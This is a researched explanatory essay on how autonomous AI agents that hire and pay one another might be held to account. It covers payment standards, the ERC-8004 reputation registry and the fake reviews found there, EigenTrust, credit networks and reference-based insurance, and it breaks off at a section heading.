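# Credit and trust networks for holding autonomous AI agents to account

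## The problem of dealing with an unknown AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as searching, writing code, placing orders and, increasingly, spending money. Agents belonging to different people and firms now hire and pay one another, often without either side knowing who is responsible for the other agent. Credit and trust networks are one proposal for making these dealings safe enough. Each participant sets a limit on how much it is willing to lose through each neighbour it trusts. Strangers deal with each other through chains of neighbours, so a cheat can take only as much as those limits allow. The other proposals, mostly older, are deposits, payments that a third party holds until someone accepts the work, verified identity, and legal liability.

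Suppose a firm's purchasing agent needs a customer list cleaned and finds another agent that offers to merge the duplicates and put the addresses in one format for 100 dollars. The firm is the purchasing agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The cleaning agent is the *counterparty*, the other side of the transaction. It also has a principal, but the firm does not know who that is.

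If the firm pays first, the cleaning agent may send nothing back, and the firm loses 100 dollars. Or the agent may send a bad file that merges two different customers called J. Smith. The firm then loses the 100 dollars plus whatever the error costs once the list is in use, which could easily exceed the price of the job. If the cleaning agent works first, the purchasing agent may take the file and never pay, and the cleaning agent's principal loses the computing time spent on it. In either order, the purchasing agent may report that a good file was bad, and the cleaning agent then loses the fee, some reputation, or both.

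### Why the usual remedies fit badly

A lawsuit over 100 dollars will usually cost more than it could recover, and it needs a named defendant and a court with authority over both sides. The agent can't be the defendant because, as Birch (2026) points out in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, agents don't yet have money, rights or liabilities of their own. A legal entity behind each agent pays from its own account, but finding that entity may not help much. If the chain of authority starts with a shell company, Birch writes, the agent's credential is properly signed but doesn't identify anyone who can be held responsible.

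Card networks offer a cheaper remedy, the chargeback, in which the buyer's bank takes the money back from the merchant after a dispute. But they wrote the time limits and rules of evidence for people who buy at human speed and dispute a single, clear order. Agents may transact thousands of times an hour and pay other agents that pay others in turn, and according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, there is no settled way to reverse such a chain when one payment goes wrong. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, observes that machine payments fall below nearly every threshold for value and above nearly every threshold for number of payments, so automatic checks tuned to human purchases fail on both measures.

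Consumers who shop through agents keep more of the old protection. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, released in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase and leaves card dispute rights in place. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects the approval step to disappear, since an agent that needs it only speeds up checkout. Wagman also describes a loss that existing rules don't clearly assign, in which an agent with a 5,000-dollar holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the spending, the airline provided the flights the agent ordered, and nobody cheated.

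Platform bans work on a human seller who has spent years building up one account, but they are much less effective against an agent's operator, who can restart the same software under a new name. Abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a fresh one is called *whitewashing*. An operator can also run many names at once. Each false identity under a single party's control is a *Sybil identity*, and a group of them can praise one another or outnumber honest reviewers. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that a single transaction on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in step), created 182 agent identities. Batches of this kind accounted for 48% of all the agents registered there. Bulk registration isn't misconduct, and some of it comes from platforms that sign up agents for their users, but it suggests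 how easily an operator could replace a banned name.

### What the firm could ask for instead

The firm might look for someone it trusts who has used the cleaner before. Trusting a stranger to some degree because someone you trust does is called *transitive trust*, which credit and trust networks quantify. The firm could also demand a *bond*, which is money that the cleaning agent or its principal deposits in advance and forfeits if misconduct is proven. Or the two sides could use *escrow*, where a third party holds the 100 dollars until the firm accepts or rejects the file.

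A bond or an escrow payment can be held by a company or by a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that moves money according to fixed rules. Such programs are attractive here because a transaction either takes effect completely or has no effect at all, as Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) explain in *AgentValve*, a proposal for a trust network of agents. But the program cannot determine whether J. Smith is one customer or two, so somebody outside it must still make that judgment.

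Discussions of "trusted agents" often fail to separate three questions: who an agent is, how it has behaved, and who pays if it misbehaves. Birch's advice to merchants is almost entirely about the first. For each order, a merchant should establish which agent placed it, whom the agent was acting for, and whether that person actually told it to place the order. These facts are useful, but they are not evidence of the quality of anyone's work, since a properly registered company can still return a useless file.

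An agent with a good record may still be unable to pay for the damage it causes. It may have cleaned lists for five hundred satisfied customers and have no money in its account when it ruins the next list. The record may not even describe the current operator, since the identities that Xiong and colleagues studied are tokens that an owner can transfer to someone else, along with their history. A nameless agent with no history that has put 500 dollars into a well-run bond could be a safer partner for a 100-dollar job than a named agent with no deposit. It therefore matters whether a scheme provides an identity, a record or money to cover losses, and most schemes provide only one of these.

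### What A2A and x402 do

Two open standards already cover the mechanics of the cleaning job. One is A2A (Agent2Agent), a messaging standard that Google launched in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes a card that lists its capabilities, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it without a person arranging the handover. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards that let a reader verify an agent's identity, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) puts the number of supporting organisations at more than 150 by April. A2A specifies how agents communicate, but not whether they should trust each other. When Google donated the standard, it listed agent identity, delegated authority, security and reputation as subjects for further standards.

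x402 is for payment. Reppel, Dalal and Kim (2025), in *Introducing x402*, announced it for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and since July 2026 a foundation with 40 members, Visa, Mastercard and Google among them, has governed it, as the Linux Foundation (2026) reported. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. In the example, the purchasing agent asks the cleaner's server for the job. The server answers with code 402 and a price. The agent signs an authorisation for 100 dollars, normally in a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks the dollar), and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. A go-between, the *facilitator*, checks the signature, puts the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's fee.

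The money moves in about a second, and x402's *FAQ* describes the standard payment as irreversible. If the file never arrives, the firm can get its 100 dollars back only if the seller chooses to send a new transfer. The *FAQ* says a future version could add escrow. The rival Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, has no refund procedure of its own either, and its *Refunds* page leaves it to the seller to return the money.

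### How much agents buy

Visa separates two kinds of agent commerce, which differ greatly in size. In one, an agent shops for a person. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counted the orders that agents placed with merchants in its network from 26 to 30 November 2026, which were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was 218 dollars, against 98 dollars for direct purchases. In the week to 29 November, over half of the agents' orders came from Muse, which Meta introduced in September, and about 80% of agents' orders went through the store's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

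The other kind, software paying software, is where the other party is most likely to be an unknown agent, but the public figures for it need care. Zhang and colleagues open with over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026 and more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October. They took the payment figure from a Coinbase blog post. The Defiant's *Brian Armstrong says Coinbase processes USD1T in stablecoin payments annually* attributes the same number to Coinbase's chief executive, and compares it with the 100 million that the company gave for the period to the end of March. The figure is therefore Coinbase's own count, and Coinbase created the protocol. Independent counts of the blockchain records are of similar size, which suggests the payments did take place, but the nature of those payments is in question.

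Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most such payments. In 21% of them, the payer and the payee were the same wallet or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets in a single linked cluster, mostly wallets first funded from the same source. These payments could be deliberate inflation or a platform's internal bookkeeping, and the researchers don't claim to know which. Facilitators cover the network fees, so faking volume costs the person doing it almost nothing. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000.

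| Measurement of x402 | Period | Payments | Value | What remains after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | Sept 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million of independent demand |
| Hodge, three blockchains | from May 2025 (published Sept 2026) | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million of likely commerce, of which 0.6% to 7.5% looks like agents |
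| Visa, with the data firm Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million, already screened | $15.0 million, already screened | |

Ling and colleagues' range is wide because the lower figure counts only money that demonstrably reached a service they could name, while the upper figure excludes only provably fictitious payments. Hodge estimates a total of about 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars. This may be too low, because a payer counted as an agent only if its payments varied in size and averaged under a dollar. That test would exclude an agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price, or a purchasing agent that spends 100 dollars a job.

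Even generous estimates of total agent transactions are small. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites an estimate of 73 million dollars over a year, about five dollars for every million that Visa processes. The average payment in Ling and colleagues' data is 32 cents. A 100-dollar cleaning job is therefore large for this market, though it is less than half of what a shopping agent typically spends. A safeguard that adds even a dollar to each deal would be useless for most purchases agents now make from one another.

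The figure of 550,000 identities comes from 8004scan.io, a website that tracks ERC-8004, a public registry for agents. Zhang and colleagues consulted the site on 7 October 2026. Xiong and colleagues examined an earlier count and found that by 13 May the registry held about 173,000 agents on three blockchains. The share with a valid description file and at least one declared service address was 3% on one blockchain, 4% on another and 15% on the third. Roughly 12,000 agents met both conditions, so another agent could have tried to hire them.

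### A test for any safeguard

For each mechanism meant to penalize misconduct, it helps to ask who loses how much when an agent cheats, whether the cheater can avoid the loss by changing identity, and who decides whether misconduct occurred.

Paying the cleaner by plain x402 does badly on all of these. If no file arrives, the firm loses 100 dollars and the cleaner's principal loses nothing, whether it carries on under the old name or a new one. Only the seller rules on the complaint, and the seller already has the money. With a card payment to an ordinary shop, the bank can take the 100 dollars back from the shop, and the shop can't easily reopen under another name, because a payment company has checked the business behind the account. The card network's rules determine who wins the dispute.

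The size of the loss matters, as well as who bears it. A seller that forfeits 10 dollars whenever it steals 100 will keep stealing. It also matters whether the party bearing the loss could have prevented the harm. Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance to whichever party can avoid them most cheaply. For a badly cleaned list, that is presumably the cleaner's principal, who chose the software and can test it, though a firm that gave vague instructions might be the better candidate. Whoever decides on misconduct can also be wrong. If the buyer's word is enough to forfeit the seller's bond, a false complaint can make an honest cleaner lose as much as a cheat would.

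## Why ratings alone fail when identities are cheap

A rating can keep a seller honest if the seller's future business is worth more than one theft. Suppose the cleaning agent's principal spends 80 dollars on computing for each 100-dollar job and keeps 20. If the agent takes the payment and does nothing, the principal keeps all 100 dollars, 80 more than from an honest job. If a bad rating then scares off every later customer, the principal loses 20 dollars for each job it would have had. Cheating therefore pays only if the principal expected fewer than four more jobs.

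Some evidence suggests that feedback works this way when traders can't shed their records. *Can Social Networks Substitute for Reputation Systems?* (Holtz, Dow and Aral, 2026) cites laboratory markets that Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels ran in 2004. Strangers traded more successfully with feedback than without it, though people who dealt repeatedly with the same partner did better still.

A bad rating is a weaker deterrent if the principal can cheat and still get the next four jobs. It can whitewash by taking a new name, or keep its name and offset the bad rating with fake praise from Sybil identities. The theft then costs it the price of a new name or a few fake reviews instead of 80 dollars in lost business. Fake reviews can also ruin an honest competitor.

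### What honest newcomers pay

Whitewashing is unattractive only if a new name is worth less than an old one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out the consequences in a model where members of a large population repeatedly meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can look up the history of any name. Some players leave and others arrive, and anyone can come back under a new name for free.

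When names are easy to change, established players can't tell a genuine newcomer from a cheat who has just taken a new name. If they treat newcomers as well as they treat each other, cheats can escape the consequences by changing names. A good deal of cooperation can still survive if, by convention, newcomers put up with bad treatment from established players until they have a record of their own.

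For the cleaning job, the dues would have to come to at least 80 dollars, for example four jobs done at cost. A cheat who changes names pays them again each time and gains nothing, but every honest new cleaner has to pay them too. If the dues take the form of a discount, at least the buyers get the money, whereas refusing to hire newcomers leaves useful work undone and benefits nobody.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no convention, even one designed to spare honest players, can sustain significantly more cooperation than dues-paying does if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. If players never made mistakes, a community could welcome every newcomer and deter betrayal by threatening to end the welcome for all after a single offense. But when mistakes happen, an accident would soon trigger that threat.

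They discuss two remedies, both of which make names scarce. One is an entry fee. If a name costs 80 dollars, buyers can trust its owner from the first job, since abandoning the name would waste that money. But a cleaner who expects to earn only 60 dollars from three jobs will never join. The fee has to match the largest theft a newcomer could commit, which is awkward in a market like x402's, where the average payment is 32 cents. Unlike a bond, the fee is also never refunded to an honest seller.

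The other remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given marketplace. It's free, but the holder can't replace it, so a bad record stays with them. Friedman and Resnick describe a way to do this while preserving anonymity. An issuer checks who the applicant is, then signs the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. The issuer knows that the person has used up their one identifier but not which one it is. This removes the dues without excluding anyone for being poor. However, the issuer must be able to recognise a repeat applicant, which is hard with people and harder with companies, since an owner can set up another company. The scheme also makes an undeserved bad rating permanent. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the principal, because one principal can run any number of agents.

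### Giving some reviewers more weight

Scarce names would also make fake reviews harder to produce. Where names stay free, the usual approach is to give some reviewers' ratings more weight than others'. The best-known method is EigenTrust. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where some members passed off corrupt files as good ones.

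Each member first scores the others it has dealt with by subtracting unsatisfactory downloads from satisfactory ones and setting negative results to zero. It then divides each score by the sum of its scores, so every member gives out one unit of trust in total, however many reviews it writes. A member's global score is the sum of the trust it receives from the others, weighted by each giver's own global score. This definition is circular, but a computer can solve it by starting from a guess and repeating the calculation until the scores stop changing.

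A group of Sybil identities that praise only one another would keep whatever trust the starting guess gave them. EigenTrust therefore returns a fixed share of trust, in every round, to a list of *pre-trusted* members, such as the network's founders. With C as the table of members' opinions, p as the pre-trusted list and a as the fixed share, the scores t satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

Suppose a network has two honest members, Ann and Bob, and a ring of Sybil identities. Ann is the only pre-trusted member, the fixed share is 10%, and Ann and Bob trust only each other. The ring's score is zero, however many identities it has. If a ring member then does one decent job for Bob, and Bob moves a tenth of his trust to it, solving the equation gives Ann 37% of all trust, Bob 33% and the ring 30%. Only 3% of all trust flows from Bob to the ring each round, but the ring's members pass it among themselves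 and lose just a tenth of their holdings per round, so their total builds up to ten times the inflow.

The method's protection depends on who the pre-trusted members are and on how careful they and their friends are. It fails if the list of pre-trusted members includes a dishonest one or simply includes everyone. An open market of agents has no obvious founders to put on the list. There are also proven limits on what any scoring rule of this general kind can achieve.

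### What ERC-8004 records

ERC-8004, the public registry mentioned earlier, lets whoever reads the reviews choose which reviewers to rely on. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it as an addition to A2A that would let agents from different organisations deal with each other without existing trust. Its three registries are smart contracts that anyone can read.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file listing its name, description and service addresses. Registration proves which file belongs to which number. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the specification, acknowledges that registration can't prove that the advertised services work or are harmless.

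According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, each feedback record in the registry holds the agent's number, the reviewer's blockchain address, a counter, a numerical value with its decimal places, two tags that indicate what the value measures, and the address of the service. The reviewer can add a link to an evidence file and a digital fingerprint of that file.

The validation registry records checks on the work itself. An agent names a validator, which examines the work and posts a result from 0 to 100. The validator might run the job again with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof that the computation ran correctly. These checks come closer than a star rating to establishing whether the customer list is any good. But the standard leaves it to others to set rewards and penalties for validators, and Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry in operation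 on the main networks during their study.

The deployed contract does very little to check feedback. It rejects reviews from the agent's registered owner or operator, and it limits the rating's size and number of decimal places. It doesn't check that the reviewer ever hired the agent, paid it or exchanged a message with it. A reviewer may cite a payment in the evidence file, but the contract doesn't verify the payment.

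The drafts of *ERC-8004* were stricter than the deployed contract. In the August 2025 version, an agent that accepted a task also authorised the customer to review it. The later draft kept this as a signed permission and required a score between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. In the discussion thread, one contributor urged the designers to drop both requirements, arguing that the permission discouraged feedback without improving it. The deployed contract has neither. A dishonest seller could have granted the permission to its own fake customers and withheld it from the people it meant to cheat. Without the permission, real victims can complain, but so can anyone who wants to damage a rival.

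### Three blockchains to May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
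| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract describes the declared services as live, but the count only required a valid file to list a service. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations have no link to a file. On BSC, nearly all have a link, but 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BSC, use the same stock description of a trading agent.

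A separate analysis, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found a similar pattern on Ethereum, where 95% of the about 34,000 agents registered by 9 June had no recorded clients. Registered agents rarely reviewed other registered agents. A commenter pointed out that these figures exclude work done elsewhere, and OB-David agreed that Ethereum's high fees probably keep much activity off the network.

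The reviews that do exist are hard to compare. The contract accepts ratings, response times and dollar revenues in the same field, and 730 records on Base give an agent's revenue. Tags only partly solve this, because some people using the tag "review" on Ethereum evidently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. The contract's summary function returns the plain average of whatever records the caller selects.

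If review values have no sensible limit, a single review can move an agent's average rating to any value. For an agent with n reviews averaging m, one more review of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to τ. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, so one review of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Restricting values to 0–100 would prevent that trick, but the attacker could still add perfect scores. Raising the average of n reviews from m to τ takes about n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) of them. An agent with four reviews averaging 80 would need four perfect scores to reach 90. Most agents need fewer because they have so few reviews. On each chain, the median agent needs only one perfect score to reach 90, so the costs in the table are the network fee for posting one review.

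Agents on Base with identifiable payments had received a median of 70 cents, 259 times the cost of the fake review. Nobody knows how much extra business a better score brings in, so this ratio doesn't measure the profit from cheating. Xiong and colleagues didn't study whether manipulation had cost any customer money. But a fake review costs only about a quarter of a cent, so very little extra business would cover it.

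### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new blockchain address needs a little of the chain's currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that sender, and so on back to a common source. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. They also joined groups across the three chains when the same addresses appeared on more than one. They counted reviewers in the same group as coordinated.

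The test catches an operator who funds fifty wallets from one account, but it could also flag fifty strangers who bought their first coins from an exchange that paid them all from one wallet. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funding sources, but they don't mention excluding exchange wallets, and they give no estimate of how often the test flags innocent people. The test would also miss an operator who funds each wallet from a different place. The 90.6% for Base is therefore not a measured rate of fraud, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

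Some of the groups are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer wallets through a contract. Each gave perfect scores to ten agents, in ten transactions, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of all the feedback on the chain. BSC has only 76 reviewers, so its percentages depend heavily on whether the test classifies a handful of accounts correctly.

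Coordinated reviewers aren't always trying to raise scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered them by 9 on BSC, and made almost no difference on Base. The Ethereum pattern looks like inflation, especially since the effect was 16 points for agents that offered a service. The patterns on BSC and Base look more like automated scoring of whatever was in the registry.

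On every chain, at least 98.7% of reviews cite neither a payment nor a task. This finding doesn't depend on the funding test, and it may matter more to a prospective customer. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent a payment in the form that x402 uses. Some may have paid another way, but the firm looking for a cleaner can't tell which.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test for whether an agent is active, so that directories can hide empty registrations. They also recommend giving each tag a fixed unit and range, and replacing the plain average with a median or a similar measure that a single extreme rating can't distort. Finally, they recommend limiting how much any reviewer can contribute, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would stop the crudest attacks. But anyone who writes about half of an agent's reviews can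 control the median, and the average reviewed agent has between two and seven reviews.

They also want each review to refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify. This would add little to the cost of lying, because an operator can pay its own agent from a second wallet and keep the money, with an x402 facilitator covering the fee. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the reviews that cited a payment and the same share of those that cited nothing. Nearly all the x402 payments cited there went into one shared escrow contract, so the blockchain doesn't show which agent earned the money.

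Another recommendation is to make influence expensive, for instance by requiring reviewers to put down a stake that they lose if someone successfully disputes the review. A contributor to the standard's discussion thread proposed that agents likewise deposit collateral in proportion to the value of the jobs they accept. After an arbitrated complaint, part of that collateral would compensate the client. Both schemes make fake identities costly, but they require someone to decide the disputes.

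Finally, the researchers would cap influence per principal instead of per address, grouping reviewers by who funded them or by verified identity. Grouping by funder would make the weakness of the first-funder test a practical problem, because honest reviewers who happened to use the same exchange would have to share one vote, and attackers would learn to fund their wallets separately.

Nobody has tested these repairs together. Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposer, received comments and revised the paper, whose current version dates from October 2026. They report no resulting change to the contracts. The standard's designers never presented the raw average as a measure of trust, though. In Ethereum's specification, they warn that unfiltered summaries are open to Sybil attacks and say they expect other services to emerge that assess reviewers. The deployed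 summary function runs only if the caller lists the reviewers it wants to count. A firm could list only companies it already trusts, which is a small-scale version of EigenTrust's pre-trusted list, but the registry has so few genuine reviews that the firm would usually get no answer.

### Social ties among human traders

If ratings are this easy to fake, existing relationships might be a better guide to whom to trust. Holtz and colleagues studied a marketplace for second-hand goods inside a large social network, without naming either. Buyers could see, for example, whether they and a seller had friends in common. The company introduced ratings state by state in the United States, choosing at random which states got them first. Twenty-five states got ratings between 5 December 2017 and 21 February 2018, and the other 24 got them on 22 February.

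The ratings made no detectable difference to how many people visited, how many items they listed, how many conversations they started or how often they reported bad behaviour. Prices and market concentration didn't change either. The estimates are fairly precise. The effect on visitors was −0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1% to 0.5%, and the interval for items listed ran from about −3% to 2%.

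Holtz and colleagues suggest that the social network already provided the trust that ratings would otherwise create. In a separate test by the company, shoppers were more likely to contact a seller when they saw social information about the seller. But the main experiment varied only the ratings, and every state had the social network throughout, so there was no comparison group of traders without social ties.

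The ratings may also have been poor. They appeared only on phones, on a profile page that users had to open, and people could rate each other after exchanging messages without having traded. Nearly nine in ten sellers listed ten items or fewer over about five months, so most had little future business to lose. Every state had ratings from 22 February, so the clean comparison between states with and without them lasted eleven weeks at most. The researchers say they couldn't rule out a benefit that builds up slowly.

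The role of the accounts probably carries over to agents more than the role of the friendships. People on this marketplace traded under their real social network profiles, which, as Holtz and colleagues note, they couldn't easily delete and replace. A seller who cheated risked an account that was valuable for other reasons, which discouraged whitewashing without an entry fee or dues for newcomers. An AI agent has no such account unless its principal links it to one. The buyers were also mostly local people who could inspect a sofa or a pram before paying, while a firm that hires a data-cleaning agent may not discover for weeks that the agent merged the J. Smiths.

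Another reason friends in common would be weaker evidence between agents is that an operator can create a thousand agents that list one another as partners, just as it can create a thousand reviewers. A connection to someone the firm already trusts is harder to fake. But as the example of Bob's one good download shows, a ring can gain a lot from a little misplaced trust if nothing limits how often it can reuse that trust.

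## How a credit network carries payments and limits losses

A credit network sets such a limit because each purchase made on trust uses up some of that trust. Participants pay with their own IOUs, promises to provide money or work later. A participant accepts IOUs from a neighbour only if it has given that neighbour a *credit line*, which is the most it is willing to let the neighbour owe it.

At least four groups invented this model independently, according to *Strategic Formation of Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2015). DeFigueiredo and Barr wanted a reputation system that colluding cheats couldn't exploit (*TrustDavis*, 2005). A second group was designing auctions in which bidders could pay through chains of credit, and a third was trying to stop spam. The fourth group, the economists Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, wanted to explain how people borrow from friends of friends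 without enforceable contracts (*Trust and Social Collateral*, 2009). *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (Dandekar, Goel and colleagues, 2010) later gave the model its common name.

### One purchase through a middleman

Suppose u cleans customer lists and w wants to hire u for a 4-dollar job. They don't know each other, but u trusts v for up to 10 dollars and v trusts w for up to 6. w gives v an IOU for 4 dollars, then v gives u its own IOU for 4 dollars, and u does the work.

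Afterwards u will accept only 6 more dollars of v's IOUs, and v will accept only 2 more dollars of w's. Two new lines of 4 dollars each now run in the opposite direction, because v will take its own IOU back from u as payment, and w will take its own back from v. If w later does a 4-dollar job for u, u's payment returns each IOU to its issuer, and the original lines go back to 10 and 6 dollars.

Now suppose that w vanishes instead. The IOU that v holds is worthless, but v still owes u 4 dollars, so the loss falls on v, who vouched for w, and not on u. If w had first used up the remaining 2 dollars of its credit line, v would have lost 6 dollars, the most it could lose.

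This protects u only if v can pay. Otherwise, the total loss is still 4 dollars, but it falls on u, who never agreed to trust w. However, u did agree to trust v, and can lose at most 10 dollars by doing so.

The example also covers only cheating by a buyer who doesn't pay. If u returns a useless file, w can refuse to honour its IOU, but then v loses 4 dollars for u's bad work. v also can't tell whether w refused because the work was bad or because w is a thief.

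### Maximum flow and cuts

For w to pay u, a chain of credit lines must lead from u to w. The *maximum flow* is the most that w can pay u through all available chains without exceeding the limit on any line. Before the purchase it was 6 dollars, the limit of the smallest credit line. If u also trusted x for 5 dollars and x trusted w for 3, this second chain would add 3 dollars, and w could buy 9 dollars' worth by splitting the payment between the two chains.

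In a large network many chains share links, so adding up the chains can count the same credit line twice. A *cut* avoids this double counting by dividing the participants into two groups, with u in one and w in the other. Its capacity is the total of the credit lines that run from u's group to w's. Every chain from u to w crosses the cut, so w can never pay more than the capacity of any cut. Ford and Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. With x included, the smallest cut puts w alone on one side and has a capacity of 6 + 3 = 9.

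### Why extra identities don't increase the loss

Similarly, an attacker can steal at most the total of the credit lines that honest participants have given to the identities the attacker controls. This total is the *cut capacity* between the two groups.

An honest participant never holds more of an identity's IOUs than the credit line it gave that identity. When the attacker disappears, the worthless IOUs held by honest participants therefore add up to no more than the cut capacity. Payments that passed through honest participants may also leave them owing each other money, but these debts cancel out across the group because each is owed to another honest participant. The group's total loss is thus at most the cut capacity, however many identities the attacker has. Credit lines between those identities don't raise this limit, whatever their size, because no honest participant accepts an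 IOU on the strength of them.

An attacker can earn more credit by doing real work for honest participants in exchange for their IOUs, which it can then spend. But the work was worth as much as the IOUs, so the attacker's net theft stays within the same limit.

The proof takes the credit lines as given, but a careless community could extend too many. If a hundred honest participants each gave every newcomer a one-dollar credit line, an attacker with a thousand identities could collect 100,000 dollars. The theorem would still hold, but the cut capacity would have grown with the number of identities. Whitewashing works in the same way, since a participant who returns under a new name starts with no credit and can do no harm until somebody extends some. Participants therefore need a rule for extending credit as they gain experience of each other. Resnick and Sami's work on such rules confirmed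 that this is harder than limiting losses on fixed credit lines.

The limit also applies only to debts, not to all the damage an agent can do. A badly merged customer list may cost the firm more than any credit line in the chain.

### References as insurance

DeFigueiredo and Barr's TrustDavis covers bad work as well as unpaid debts. Each link is a *reference*, by which one member accepts limited liability for another. A member who gives a seller a 100-dollar reference is prepared to reimburse a buyer for up to 100 dollars if the seller doesn't deliver. Before committing to a particular sale, the member checks who is asking and whether anyone else is already relying on the same reference, since one reference could otherwise back several sales at once. A newcomer nobody knows can leave a deposit with a member, who then gives references for the newcomer.

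In one example, a buyer insures a $150 purchase. A member whom the buyer trusts backs the seller for $100, and a second member backs the seller for the other $50. The buyer has no reason to trust the second member, so the first member backs the second for that $50. If the goods don't arrive, the buyer collects $100 from the first member and $50 from the second. If the second refuses to pay, the first pays that $50 as well. The seller arranges similar cover in case the buyer doesn't pay.

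Members charge for references, and DeFigueiredo and Barr worked out a ceiling and a floor for the price. The ceiling is what it would cost the buyer to get the same protection without a reference. Their buyer wants three shirts at 50 dollars each. Another shop sells the shirts for 100 dollars, and the buyer suspects that these are inferior copies worth 25. Instead of buying three, the buyer could buy two, add 30 dollars to the 50 saved, and lend out the 80 dollars at 25% interest, which returns 100. If the shirts are good, the 100 dollars buys the third from the other shop. If they are bad, the two shirts sell for 50 dollars, and with the 100 this recovers the 150 that the buyer originally meant to spend. A reference is therefore worth at most 30 dollars. (The interest rate is only there to make the numbers simple. At zero interest the same reasoning gives 50 dollars.)

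This method needs a second shop and somewhere to resell the goods. The ceiling would be hard to calculate for most custom work by AI agents because the buyer can't easily resell it. For example, no other firm would buy a badly cleaned list of someone else's customers.

The floor comes from the insurer's need to stay solvent. Suppose a sale fails with probability p, and the insurer puts a fraction f of its fund at risk in return for a premium of x per dollar insured. Over many such sales the fund grows only if

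(1 − p) log(1 + fx) + p log(1 + fx − f) > 0.

For a 100-dollar sale with a 5% chance of failure, an insurer with a very large fund must charge only a little over 5 dollars. An insurer with a 200-dollar fund must charge about 6.70 dollars, because a few early failures could ruin it. On a 32-cent payment, the average in x402's market, the premium would be around 2 cents, which would also have to cover the cost of investigating complaints.

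DeFigueiredo and Barr acknowledged that the system could collapse if many insurers underestimated the chance of failure, and they left simulations of this for later work. They expected insurers to estimate the risk well because data on online sales would be plentiful. The formula also treats failures as independent, but if hundreds of sellers are AI agents running on the same language model, one fault in the model could produce hundreds of claims at once.

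A buyer who asks strangers for references could also receive the goods, deny it, and collect the insured amount. To prevent this, buyers ask only their direct neighbours for cover, and each neighbour obtains its own cover from the next member along the chain. Each insurer also limits its liability to the smaller of the amounts for which it trusts the buyer and the seller. A false claim then takes money from someone who chose to trust the liar. TrustDavis still leaves the insurer to find out whether the buyer or the seller caused a sale to fail.

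Members can build up references out of profits. After a profitable trade, a member sets aside part of the gain in a fund used only to back that trading partner. If the partner later cheats, the loss comes out of money the member would not have had without the partner.

### What makes an intermediary pay

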